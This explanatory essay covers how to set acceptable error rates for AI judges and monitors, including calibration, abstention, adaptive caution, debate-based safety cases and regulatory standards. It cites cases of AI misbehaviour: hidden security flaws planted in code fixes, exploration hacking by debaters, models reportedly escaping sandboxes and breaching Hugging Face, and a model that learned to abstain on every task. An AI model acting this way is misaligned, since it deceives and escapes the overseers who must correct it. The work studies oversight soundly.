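Comparing a new checker with current practice sets a low standard if current practice catches little. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, the paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If a new checker were allowed to refuse up to ten percentage points fewer, one that refused only 4% could pass, given a large enough test. The staff should first establish how much bad work the current method catches, then allow the new one to miss only a small part of that.

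Small losses can also add up. If the laboratory replaced its method five times and each new method was two points worse than the last, the false acceptance rate would rise from 8% to 18%. An absolute limit prevents this. The staff could require a new judge to be no more than two points worse than current practice and to have a false acceptance rate below 10%, both with 95% confidence. The judge in the example passes both tests, since the upper confidence bound on its false acceptance rate is about 9.8%. With enough test programs, a successor that approved 10.2% of broken programs could pass a comparison with this judge, but it would exceed the absolute limit.

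## Calibration and abstention

The laboratory's judge does not have to be right about every program if its confidence shows which verdicts are doubtful. The staff could act on the confident verdicts and have a person decide the rest.

An overseer is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be right. Calibration is different from accuracy. An overseer that is right 95% of the time but always reports 99.9% confidence is accurate but badly calibrated, because it makes 50 times as many mistakes as its confidence implies. Few people would want to rely on an overseer that is right only 60% of the time, even though it would be perfectly calibrated if it always reported 60% confidence.

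### Measuring calibration

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts verdicts with similar confidence into groups and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

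ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

Lower is better for both. Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts. It is 90% sure of five, of which four are right, and 60% sure of the other five, of which three are right. Then

Brier score = (4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.205

ECE = 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.05

If the judge had claimed to be 70% sure every time, its ECE would be a perfect 0, since seven of the ten verdicts were right. But its confidence would no longer help decide which verdicts to recheck. The Brier score would get slightly worse (0.21), because it also depends on how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Researchers often measure this separation directly with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no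 better than chance.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested AI judges that chose the better of two chatbot answers. On one dataset, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people 72.4% of the time, but it was overconfident, with an ECE of about 0.22. The AUROC of its stated confidence was only 0.55. Showing it examples of five people's past choices, one person at a time, and averaging its answers cut its ECE to 0.095. With the same method, Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, was slightly better calibrated (ECE 0.075) but agreed with people less often (68.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% for GPT-4-turbo). Examples with random choices also cut GPT-4-turbo's ECE, to 0.113, so most of the improvement on this dataset didn't come from imitating real people.

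Calibration scores can mislead when researchers calculate them separately for right and wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues did this for the expert models that advised their judges, counting "high" confidence as 75%, "medium" as 50% and "low" as 25%. GLM-4.6 had Brier scores of about 0.07 when it was right and 0.54 when it was wrong. They describe this as good calibration on right answers and poor calibration on wrong ones, but a model that always reported high confidence would score about 0.06 and 0.56. GLM-4.6 must have reported high confidence more than 90% of the time in both cases, so its confidence was almost no help in telling whether it was right.

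### Passing on the uncertain cases

An overseer abstains when it declines to give a verdict and passes the case on. Coverage is the share of cases it decides, and the error rate on answered cases is the share of those verdicts that are wrong.

Suppose a judge gets 60 of 1,000 verdicts wrong in a new test. It was confident in 800 of the verdicts, and 8 of those were wrong. The other 52 errors were among the remaining 200. If the judge abstains on those 200, its coverage is 80% and its error rate on the cases it answers falls from 6% to 1%.

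This helps only if someone can judge the 200 cases. If people decide them with a 10% error rate, they make 20 mistakes, and the whole procedure has a 2.8% error rate. If they accept the judge's tentative verdicts, all 60 errors remain. Reviewers may do worse on these cases than they usually do. When Jung and colleagues had several people assess each case, an average of 90% sided with the majority on cases the AI judges had answered, but only 82% did on cases where the judges had abstained.

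Lowering the confidence cut-off raises coverage and usually the error rate. The table shows this trade-off for the 1,000 verdicts, starting with the most confident. The last column is the 95% upper limit on the true error rate.

| Coverage | Verdicts answered | Errors | Error rate on answered cases | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
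| 80% | 800 | 8 | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 900 | 28 | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | 7.4% |

If the judge's confidence were useless, the curve of error rate against coverage would be flat at about 6%. If its confidence were perfect, the 60 errors would be the 60 least confident verdicts, and the error rate would stay at zero up to 94% coverage. Two judges' curves can cross, so the laboratory should compare judges at the coverage it needs.

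Jung and colleagues' cascade of AI judges disagreed with people a third less often than GPT-4 alone, but it left about two fifths of cases undecided. In the cascade, a cheap model judges first, stronger models take over if it isn't confident enough, and the system abstains if none of them is. On real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 disagreed with people 22.2% of the time when it judged every case. The cascade disagreed with them 19.8% of the time when it decided 78% of cases, and 14.8% when it decided 61%. It passes cases only to other AI models, so a laboratory that used it would still have to find people to judge the undecided ones.

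### From a target error rate to a cut-off

Conformal methods use a sample of labelled cases to choose a cut-off that keeps the error rate below a target. Simply picking the lowest cut-off at which the observed error rate meets the target often fails, because the observed rate may be low by luck.

Jung and colleagues use a related method, fixed-sequence testing, which relies on the upper limit instead. The staff start with a strict cut-off and gradually lower it for as long as the upper limit stays within the target. In the table, they would stop at 80% coverage for a target of 2% and at 30% for a target of 1%, even though the observed error rate at 80% coverage is exactly 1%. Because they test the cut-offs in a fixed order and stop at the first failure, trying several does not increase the risk of choosing a bad one.

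The guarantee is that, with 95% probability, the true error rate on answered cases is no higher than the target. The other 5% covers the chance that the labelled sample was unusually easy. Conformal methods in the strict sense usually guarantee only that the error rate meets the target on average over all the samples the staff might have drawn, so it could be higher with the sample they did draw.

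Fixed-sequence testing assumes that the labelled cases and the later ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Strict conformal methods make a slightly weaker assumption, that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. Neither method needs a calibrated judge. If the judge's confidence poorly predicts whether it is correct, the cut-off ends up very high and coverage very low.

Jung and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 random splits of the chatbot data. It was meant to guarantee 85% agreement with people in at least 90% of runs, and it reached that level in 91%. Choosing the cut-off from GPT-4's observed error rate reached it in 54% of runs, and taking GPT-4's confidence at face value reached it in 0.1%. The guarantee also held when the labelled answers came from different chatbots than the later answers.

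Later results are more mixed. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation before abstaining. Its observed error rate was at or below the target in every configuration tested, and it answered more cases than a judge that abstained immediately. But *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tried the cascade with newer models and its own confidence measure, and the share of runs that met the target ranged from 95% on one dataset to 52% on another. Some runs will miss a target by chance because the test set is finite, but a laboratory should still check that the promised error rate holds on its own tasks.

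### Adjusting caution during use

A fixed cut-off can fail when the work changes. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a system that adjusts its caution after every decision. An AI agent offers several possible actions with a score *U* for how useful each seems, and one of the actions is a safe fallback such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers also score each action. The penalty *Δ* for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the fallback. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

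*U* − *λΔ*

where *λ* is the level of caution. When people find out how much harm the action did, on a scale from 0 to 1, the system updates *λ*:

new *λ* = *λ* + *η* × (harm − *α*)

Here *α* is the target rate of harm and *η* is the step size. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.1, a harmful action raises *λ* by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. One harmful action therefore offsets 19 harmless ones, so *λ* has no net change when 5% of actions are harmful.

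If the system always chooses the fallback once *λ* reaches some level *L*, and *λ* starts at *λ*₀, the average harm over *n* decisions is at most

*α* + ((*L* − *λ*₀)/*η* + 1) / *n*

For example, if *L* is 0.8, *λ*₀ is 0 and *η* is 0.1, the average could exceed the target by up to 9 percentage points after 100 decisions, but by less than 0.1 points after 10,000. The bound holds for any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an opponent, so it doesn't require future work to resemble past work.

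Overman and Bayati tested the system on 300 real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough fix for each bug. For about half of the bugs, the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the thorough fix. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the fixes after seeing four random files from the project.

| | Repairs with a planted flaw | Faults solved |
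|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal repair | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough repair | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of planted flaws stayed close to the target or below it, but this doesn't show that the overseers were good at spotting flaws. A laboratory could reach 5% by ignoring the overseers and using the thorough repair on a random 9% of the faults and the minimal repair on the rest. That would solve about 13.5% of the faults, only two or three fewer out of 300 than the system solved. As with the fixed cut-off, poor overseers make the system cautious rather than unsafe, so the staff have to check how much useful work gets through.

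In a text adventure game with moral choices, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% gave violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7% over 100 steps, compared with 21.5% for an unrestricted agent. With the 15% target, the agent scored about as well as the unrestricted one.

The laboratory's greatest difficulty would be finding out about the harm. If nobody notices a permission bug, the system counts the approval as harmless and becomes less cautious. Overman and Bayati show that limited delays and random errors in the feedback do little damage, but this result does not cover a reviewer who regularly misses the same kind of bug. They also acknowledge that the system needs a fallback that is actually safe, and that it is less suitable for very rare catastrophes because it controls only a long-run average.

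### Answers that nobody checked

Fixed cut-offs and adjustable caution both depend on someone learning which verdicts were wrong. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which an auditor model flags answers that it thinks are wrong, and a more expensive judge, such as a person or a debate, reviews all of them. The judge also reviews a random share of the unflagged answers, so the protocol does not simply assume that they are correct. An answer that the judge never saw has no verdict, and nobody should record it as verified.

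If the laboratory reviews a random 10% of the 800 confident verdicts, it will find about one of the 8 errors on average. Recording the other 720 as correct would put about seven wrong verdicts into the data for training the next judge. To estimate the total number of errors, the staff should count each error in the random sample ten times. This estimate is unbiased but imprecise. The sample of 80 has a 43% chance of containing no errors, and a clean sample would show only that the error rate is below about 3.7%.

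Agarwal and colleagues point out that the estimate also reflects the reviewer's verdicts rather than the truth. They did not test this protocol. Their experiments used programming tasks, where automatic tests could check every answer.

### Confident mistakes

A judge that is well calibrated on average can still be badly calibrated on hard cases. Suppose 20 of the 800 confident verdicts are about changes to who can access a file, and 6 of the 8 errors are among them. Confident verdicts are then wrong 1% of the time overall but 30% of the time on access changes. A guarantee that covers only the average error rate on answered cases allows this. The staff should therefore require the error limit to hold separately for each group of hard cases they defined in advance. Showing an error rate below 1% takes about 300 cases without a mistake, so for a rare group it may be less work to send every case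 to a person.

Reviewing the least confident answers does little to catch confident mistakes. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested this on models answering financial questions. When reviewers checked 20% of the answers, chosen by confidence measures based on the models' outputs, they caught 7–25% of the confident errors. Checking a random 20% would have caught about 20%. When detectors that use the models' internal activity chose the answers, reviewers caught 26–40%.

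Training on the judge's verdicts could make this problem worse. Training selects for mistakes that the judge misses, and if only confident approvals earn a reward, it selects for mistakes that the judge confidently approves. It also breaks the assumption behind the cut-off, because the policy's programs no longer come from the distribution the staff sampled. The staff must therefore also reset the cut-off using fresh, independently labelled outputs from the current policy, and keep auditing a random sample of confident approvals.

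### Overseers that rarely answer

An overseer that always abstains makes no errors on answered cases, so it meets any error target. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) describes a system of several models that either acts on an answer or defers. With an error budget of 10%, the system deferred on every case in every dataset. With a budget of 30%, it acted on 64–97% of cases in three datasets, but on none in a fourth.

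Training can have the same effect. Agarwal and colleagues gave a programming model a reward of 1 for a correct program, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong program. The model learned to abstain and did so on all 400 tasks in a later test, so it made no mistakes but solved none of the tasks.

An acceptance criterion therefore needs a minimum coverage as well as a maximum error rate, such as "at most 2% errors on answered cases, with at least 70% coverage". The minimum should also apply to any group of hard cases the laboratory wants the judge to handle. Otherwise, the judge could reach 70% by answering only the easy cases.

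The staff can also test whether a judge abstains on the right cases by making it answer all of them. Agarwal and colleagues did this with a model from their main experiment, which had learned to abstain often but not always. In one set of tasks, its forced answers failed on 86% of the tasks where it would have abstained and on 58% of the whole set. It was therefore abstaining mostly on tasks it could not do. If the two rates had been equal, abstaining would have reduced the number of tasks it answered without making its remaining answers more reliable.

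### Limited time for review

Each abstention takes reviewers' time. If each of the 200 uncertain programs takes 15 minutes to review, the reviewers need 50 hours. If they have only 25 hours, the laboratory can raise coverage to 90%, but this increases the error rate on answered cases from 1% to 3.1%.

The reviewers also need time for random audits of the confident verdicts. Dividing these audits equally among confidence levels can waste effort. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compared ways of estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy on an exam from 200 human labels. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points when the labels were divided equally among confidence levels, and 2.5 when they were divided in proportion to the size of each level. A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so proportional division helps only a little. None of the three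 methods is precise enough to tell a 1% error rate from a 3% one.

Checking the least confident verdicts first isn't always the best use of a reviewer's time. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) recommends that the ranking also take into account how much harm an error would do, whether the reviewer could do anything about it and how long the review would take. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, this ranking caught about as many wrong answers as ranking by risk alone, but left less harm that review could have prevented. This result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which kinds of error reviewers can act on, so a laboratory would need its own estimates.

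The criterion should therefore limit how many cases the judge may refer to reviewers, based on the hours they have. The staff should test the judge and the reviewers together at that workload, because people in a hurry may approve almost everything. They also need a rule for cases nobody has time to review. Suppose the policy starts writing twice as many programs, so that the judge refers 400 instead of 200, and the reviewers can still handle only 200. If the laboratory lets the judge's tentative verdicts stand for the other 200, about 52 of them will be wrong. It would be safer to hold the unreviewed programs back until someone can read them.

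## How the required error rate depends on the use

The laboratory's judge approved 20 of 200 broken programs and refused 30 of 800 working ones. Those error rates may be easily low enough for choosing which draft a programmer reads first, but far too high for deciding whether to delete a customer's data.

### One judge, four uses

| Use of the verdict | Costlier error | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking drafts for a person to edit | False acceptance, slightly | The editor can discard a bad draft, and another good one is usually available |
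| Supplying a training reward | False acceptance, if the errors follow a pattern | The policy can learn to repeat whatever wins approval |
| Alerting a human reviewer | False acceptance, until false alarms overwhelm the reviewer | A false alarm costs minutes, but nobody looks at a missed case |
| Giving sole permission for an irreversible act | False acceptance, by far | Nobody can undo the act, whereas a refusal usually only delays it |

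When the judge ranks drafts, only their order matters. If the policy writes five independent drafts of each program and 80% of drafts work, even a judge that rejects half of the working drafts and 90% of the broken ones will approve at least one of the five 93% of the time. A false rejection therefore does little harm, and a false acceptance wastes some of the editor's time. On a hard task where only one draft in five works, rejecting that draft does more harm.

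Training depends on how much more often the judge approves good programs than bad ones. If the judge refuses a share *r* of good programs and approves a share *m* of bad ones, the difference is 1 − *r* − *m*, or about 0.86 for the laboratory's judge. Random errors of either kind shrink this difference equally and slow learning. Systematic errors are worse, and false acceptances are usually more harmful than false refusals because training can make the wrongly approved programs more common. If the judge always refuses one valid programming style, the policy can usually switch to another that works.

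A monitor that alerts a reviewer can be useful despite many false alarms, as long as the reviewer has time to check the alerts. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day and 10 are harmful. A monitor that flags 9 of those and 2% of the harmless actions produces about 209 alerts, which take more than ten hours to review at three minutes each. A less sensitive setting might catch only 8 harmful actions but cut the false alarms to 50, reducing the review time to about three hours. One reviewer could realistically handle that, so the less sensitive setting may stop more harm. How disruptive a false alarm is also depends on the design. OpenAI describes a monitor for long-running agents that pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the agent continue if nothing is wrong.

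When a judge's approval is the only permission an agent needs, no reviewer or editor can catch a mistake. False acceptance is nearly always the worse error in this case, but a refusal could also do permanent harm, for example by delaying an agent that needs to disconnect a server during an attack. The staff therefore have to consider what happens if the act does not go ahead.

### Deriving the decision rule

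Let *L* be the cost of accepting a bad output and *B* the cost of refusing a good one. Let *q* be the chance that this output is bad, given the judge's verdict and anything else the staff know. Accepting it has an expected cost of *qL*, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*B*. The staff should accept when

*qL* < (1 − *q*)*B*

which rearranges to

*q* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If the two errors are equally harmful (*L* = *B*), the limit is 1/2, so the staff should accept any output that is more likely to be good than bad. If accepting a bad output is 999 times as harmful as rejecting a good one (*L* = 999*B*), the limit is 1 in 1,000.

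The laboratory's judge approved 790 programs, of which 20 (about 2.5%) were broken, and refused 210, of which 180 (about 86%) were broken. If *L* = *B*, the staff should follow both kinds of verdict. If *L* = 999*B*, the approved programs are broken about 25 times as often as is acceptable, so the staff should refuse every program, whatever the judge's verdict.

The staff should follow this judge's verdicts if accepting a bad program is between 1/6 and 38.5 times as bad as refusing a good one. These limits are the ratios of good to bad programs among those the judge refuses (30/180) and those it approves (770/20). Below that range the staff should accept every program, and above it they should accept none.

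The limit applies to the chance that an approved output is bad, which is different from the false acceptance rate *m*. If a share *b* of all outputs are bad, the judge's approvals meet the limit when

*m* < (*B*/*L*) × (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*) / *b*

With *L* = 999*B* and 20% of programs broken, the judge may approve at most 0.39% of broken programs. By the rule of three, showing this would require testing the judge on nearly 800 broken programs without it approving any. If only 1% of programs were broken, the same use would allow a false acceptance rate of 9.5%, and the laboratory's judge would nearly qualify. The same judge can therefore be acceptable for a riskier use if the policy writes fewer broken programs.

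Often the staff can also refer a case to a person. If a referral costs *C* and the person is always right, the staff should accept only when *qL* is below *C*, and refuse only when (1 − *q*)*B* is below *C*. With *L* = 999*B* and *C* = 0.1*B*, they should accept when *q* is below about 0.01%, refuse when it is above 90%, and refer everything in between. At this cost, the option to refer makes the limit for automatic acceptance ten times stricter.

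### Costs that are hard to price

The rule depends only on the ratio of *L* to *B*, but even that can be hard to estimate when the loss is somebody's medical records or the public's trust. Staff can work backwards from a proposed cut-off. If they would accept a 1% chance of destroying the records, they are treating that loss as 99 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. If nobody will defend that number, the cut-off is probably too loose. Staff can also decide that some acts always need a person's approval, without estimating the ratio.

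When the loss from a bad output is uncertain, the limit on the error rate should be based on the average loss, which can be much larger than the typical loss. Suppose a bad output causes a loss of 10*B* in 99% of cases and 100,000*B* in the other 1%. The average loss is about 1,010*B*, so the limit is about 0.1%. Using the typical loss of 10*B* would give a limit of about 9%.

The rule treats each decision separately, but some errors do more damage as they build up. If bugs interact, *n* unfixed bugs might add *n*² hours of work a month. The first bug adds one hour, and the hundredth adds 199. If refusing a good program wastes one hour, the limit should fall from 50% for the first bug to 0.5% for the hundredth. A judge that was good enough for a new project may be too lenient for an old one full of bugs.

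The people who choose the threshold may not bear the losses from mistakes. Suppose *L* is 999*B*, but the laboratory pays only 1% of it, in refunds, while its customers suffer the rest. A laboratory that counted only its own losses would accept a 9% chance of a bad output instead of 0.1%. A bank that has to repay stolen money may instead be too strict and block too many honest payments, because its customers bear most of the inconvenience. Counting everyone's losses would correct both errors, but the customers may need a say in who sets the threshold, since they know best how much a mistake harms them.

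### When later training can correct the errors

The required error rate is much less strict in the low-stakes setting that Christiano defined in 2021. In that setting, the largest possible loss from one decision (*ρ*) multiplied by the number of decisions before retraining (*k*) is small compared with everything at stake.

Suppose a coding agent takes 200 actions an hour, and the worst of them costs $5 to fix. If the staff retrain it weekly, it takes 33,600 actions between retrainings and can do at most $168,000 of damage. With a 1% error rate, the expected damage is at most $1,680. Daily retraining would cut both amounts to a seventh. But if one of the possible actions destroys a database worth $10 million, *ρ* is $10 million, and the laboratory could lose the full amount even if it retrained the agent hourly.

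A 1% error rate could therefore be acceptable for the first agent, but only if somebody notices the errors. For the second agent, it could be dangerously high.

### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues use this low-stakes setting in their 2025 safety case sketch for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. Their hypothetical agent does AI research in an offline data centre, and developers train it through debate. One debater, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The developers would have to defend four claims:

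1. Training has brought the debaters close to the game's equilibrium.
2. Near that equilibrium, the agent's error rate is at most *ε*′.
3. During use, the error rate never drifts above *ε*.
4. An error rate of *ε* cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

An equilibrium is a state in which neither debater could do better by changing its own strategy. To show that training had come close to one, the developers would need a proof that models with realistic computing power can play equilibrium strategies, and signs that further training brings little extra reward. But training can also stall because the debaters have settled into mediocre strategies that small changes don't improve, and UK AISI has no good evidence that this won't happen. The debaters might also deliberately avoid trying a successful strategy so that training does not reinforce it, which is known as exploration hacking. One proposed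 check is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that the prover wasn't exploration hacking, but nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

The error bound near equilibrium is hard to test because debate is meant for questions whose answers people cannot check. UK AISI therefore compares debate with a hypothetical process, far too large to run, that would produce every possible argument and counterargument and have simulated human judges settle each line of debate. Developers need to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and they need good reasons to think that the process usually finds the truth.

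The proof fails if a debater can win with an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither debater can find with a practical amount of computation. Buhl and colleagues believed that their new form of debate would avoid this problem, but only on questions where small changes in the estimated probabilities do not change the final answer. They offered no evidence that research questions usually meet this condition. If a question does not meet it, their method returns no answer, so the agent would be less useful but not necessarily less safe.

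Human judgement also has to be free of large systematic errors. Trial debates about questions with known answers could measure these, and the developers would need separate evidence that a model imitating the human judges doesn't add errors of its own. But good judgement about mathematics might not carry over to research that nobody can check. UK AISI also lists the difficulty of knowing what level of systematic error would be low enough.

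In the sketch, every answer and action gets a debate during use, and the developers regularly retrain the agent on the results. To support the claim about drift, they would have to show that they retrain it often enough and that the updates reach every running copy. Retraining keeps the agent close to what the debates reward, so the claim also depends on the earlier error bound.

To argue that errors are tolerable, the developers need to estimate how many bad actions would cause serious harm, such as a convincing but false research paper. Then they can calculate the chance of at least that many in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions and serious harm takes at least five bad ones. If errors are independent, an error rate of 0.1% gives about a 0.4% chance of five or more, and an error rate of 1% gives about a 97% chance. The calculation also assumes that bad actions in one run cannot add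 to those in another, which is why the developers reset the data centre each time.

UK AISI adds a stricter check on the finished paper, which must pass several debates in a row. If the judge approves 10% of false papers in each debate and the errors are independent, only 0.1% of false papers pass three debates. If the same flaw fools the judge every time, the figure stays at 10%. The judge also rejects more sound papers when there are more debates. If the judge approves 95% of sound papers in each debate, again with independent errors, about 86% pass all three.

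Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques are enough to turn the sketch into a strong safety argument. They describe the lack of exploration guarantees as a major gap, and for a model that might scheme, the claim about training is probably the weakest. A non-scheming model would not deliberately hide its best strategies, so the remaining problem is that training can stall. For such a model, the error bound looks weakest, because it depends on an unproven condition and unmeasured human errors. Experiments so far offer little reassurance. In the five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, judges still approved 22–47% of wrong answers after a debate, although those debaters had not been trained towards an equilibrium.

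The argument also does not apply where one bad action could be catastrophic. In that case, the claim that some errors are tolerable is false by definition, and retraining after the action comes too late to support the claim about drift. UK AISI suggests debating candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, but considers this only a partial solution.

### How OpenAI's requirements change by stage

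Companies already vary their safeguards with the stakes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, so it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring and trains its frontier models without live internet access. In the decision rule, a sandbox lowers *L*, the harm from a bad action. When employees then use the model for practical work, it may have access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the post. A bad action can now do more harm, so OpenAI depends more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls built into the system. External deployment then brings the model to more people and organisations.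 An overseer good enough for the sandbox might not be good enough for internal or external deployment.

IT之家 reports times from the post, not error rates, such as OpenAI's ability to stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop command. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model in training reached the live internet in September, a monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The article also reports that OpenAI replayed the activity of the agents that in July broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face's systems.

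Response times matter for the same reason as the delay before retraining, because stopping a system quickly gives it less time to do damage. But response times cover only the incidents that a monitor notices. The replay is also a weak test, because OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring after that incident.

OpenAI publishes some error rates for its overseers, such as the 90.3% recall of its judge of agent actions, but it does not seem to publish a pass mark. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that decisions about training and deployment combine fixed tests, observations from real use, controlled experiments and adversarial testing, but it sets no maximum error rate. It adds that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine use, so OpenAI has other AI agents search for them. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen.

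OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly bars deployment of a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. At the "Critical" level, the same condition also applies during development. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists instantaneous or irremediable harm among its criteria for the severe risks it covers, so the framework is meant for high-stakes cases. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the standard is too vague to mean much, since sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right requirement at any level of capability.

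The objection is fair, but a precise number would not help if nobody could test it. OpenAI could probably state a limit for common, checkable errors, such as a judge approving commands that delete files. For a failure that may happen once in ten million uses, a published limit might look rigorous without being testable.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Vague standards matter more once laws rely on them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies' frameworks, observes that new legislation increasingly treats them as a way to hold companies accountable.

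The EU AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and providers must declare that level and how they measured it.

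Neither article sets a maximum error rate. Article 14 does set a minimum number of reviewers for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule doesn't limit how often those reviewers can be wrong, so two people who approve nearly everything could comply while catching very few false matches.

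A single accuracy threshold for the whole Act would make little sense, because a wrong match at a border and a wrong rejection from a job do such different harm. But the duty to declare accuracy is useful, because a buyer who knows the error rates and how common bad cases are can apply the decision rule to the harm that errors would do in their own use.

### Industries that set numerical limits

Aviation regulators set numerical limits on failure rates, and the limits are stricter for failures that do more harm. US and European guidance for large aircraft allows a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system about once in a billion flight hours. A hazardous failure, which could kill a few people, may happen about once in 10 million hours, and a major failure about once in 100,000 hours.

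Regulators derived the strictest figure, one in a billion flight hours for each possible catastrophic failure, from past accident rates. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems, which gives one per 10 million hours. Regulators divided that rate among about 100 possible catastrophic failures.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, is a closer match for an overseer because it covers devices that must act when something goes wrong, such as a valve that shuts off gas. The lowest level requires such a device to fail in fewer than 1 in 10 emergencies, and the highest in fewer than 1 in 10,000. The laboratory's judge missed 1 in 10 broken programs, so it would fall just short of the lowest level.

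Aircraft failure limits are an imperfect comparison for AI oversight, mostly because of how engineers show that they have met them. Engineers measure how often each part fails and calculate how often several would fail together. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one failure per billion hours through flight testing alone would take about 340,000 years of flying without a failure. The calculation works for pumps and sensors, which wear out in familiar ways and often have independent backups. We can't yet divide a neural network into components with known failure rates.

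Even in aviation, regulators control design errors in flight software through rules for how carefully developers must specify, review and test the code, rather than by setting a limit on the probability of such errors. The rules are stricter where a failure would do more harm. An AI judge's blind spots resemble design errors more than worn parts. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration and expects that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

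The units also differ, so a limit per flight hour must be converted into a limit on a judge's errors per verdict. If a judge permitted 1,000 irreversible acts an hour, a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would mean one per trillion verdicts.

Aviation also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, so the rule can be applied without estimating probabilities. A laboratory following this rule would never let one judge alone approve an action that could be catastrophic. It would need a second check that does not share the judge's mistakes.

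A laboratory can work backwards from the harm it would tolerate to the error rate it needs, using its own numbers. Suppose the staff would tolerate one wrongly deleted database in ten years. Agents ask to delete 1,000 databases a day, and one of those requests is a mistake. That makes about 3,650 mistaken requests in ten years, so the judge may approve at most 1 in 3,650 of them. Showing this would require testing the judge on nearly 11,000 mistaken requests without it approving any. Keeping every deleted database for 30 days would be far easier, and would give customers time to notice a mistake and get their data back.

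## How long a finding of adequacy holds

The judge, the policy, the tasks and the use can all change within months of a test. The old result can then mislead the staff even if the test was fair and the policy never schemes.

### What changes after the test

The policy usually gets better. In the earlier example, the judge missed 16 of 20 permission bugs but only 4 of the other 180 broken programs. If the next policy still writes those permission bugs but makes none of the other mistakes, the judge's false acceptance rate rises from 10% to 80%. Users are slightly better off, because 16 broken programs reach them instead of 20. But staff who still believe the judge catches nine broken programs in ten might trust it with riskier work.

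Tasks also get longer, which gives the judge more chances to miss something. If the judge misses a harmful error in 0.1% of an agent's steps, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is about 1% in a 10-step task and 63% in a 1,000-step task.

New users can raise the average failure rate in a similar way. Suppose 1% of approved programs are broken. If new users then account for 4% of approvals, and a quarter of the programs approved for them are broken, the overall rate nearly doubles.

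The laboratory may also replace the judge or change what it reads. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a UK AISI test in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the earlier model's full written reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the difference. Perhaps the reasoning made some violations look justified. Reading the reasoning helped in other experiments, but the staff can't assume that giving a judge more information will improve its judgments.

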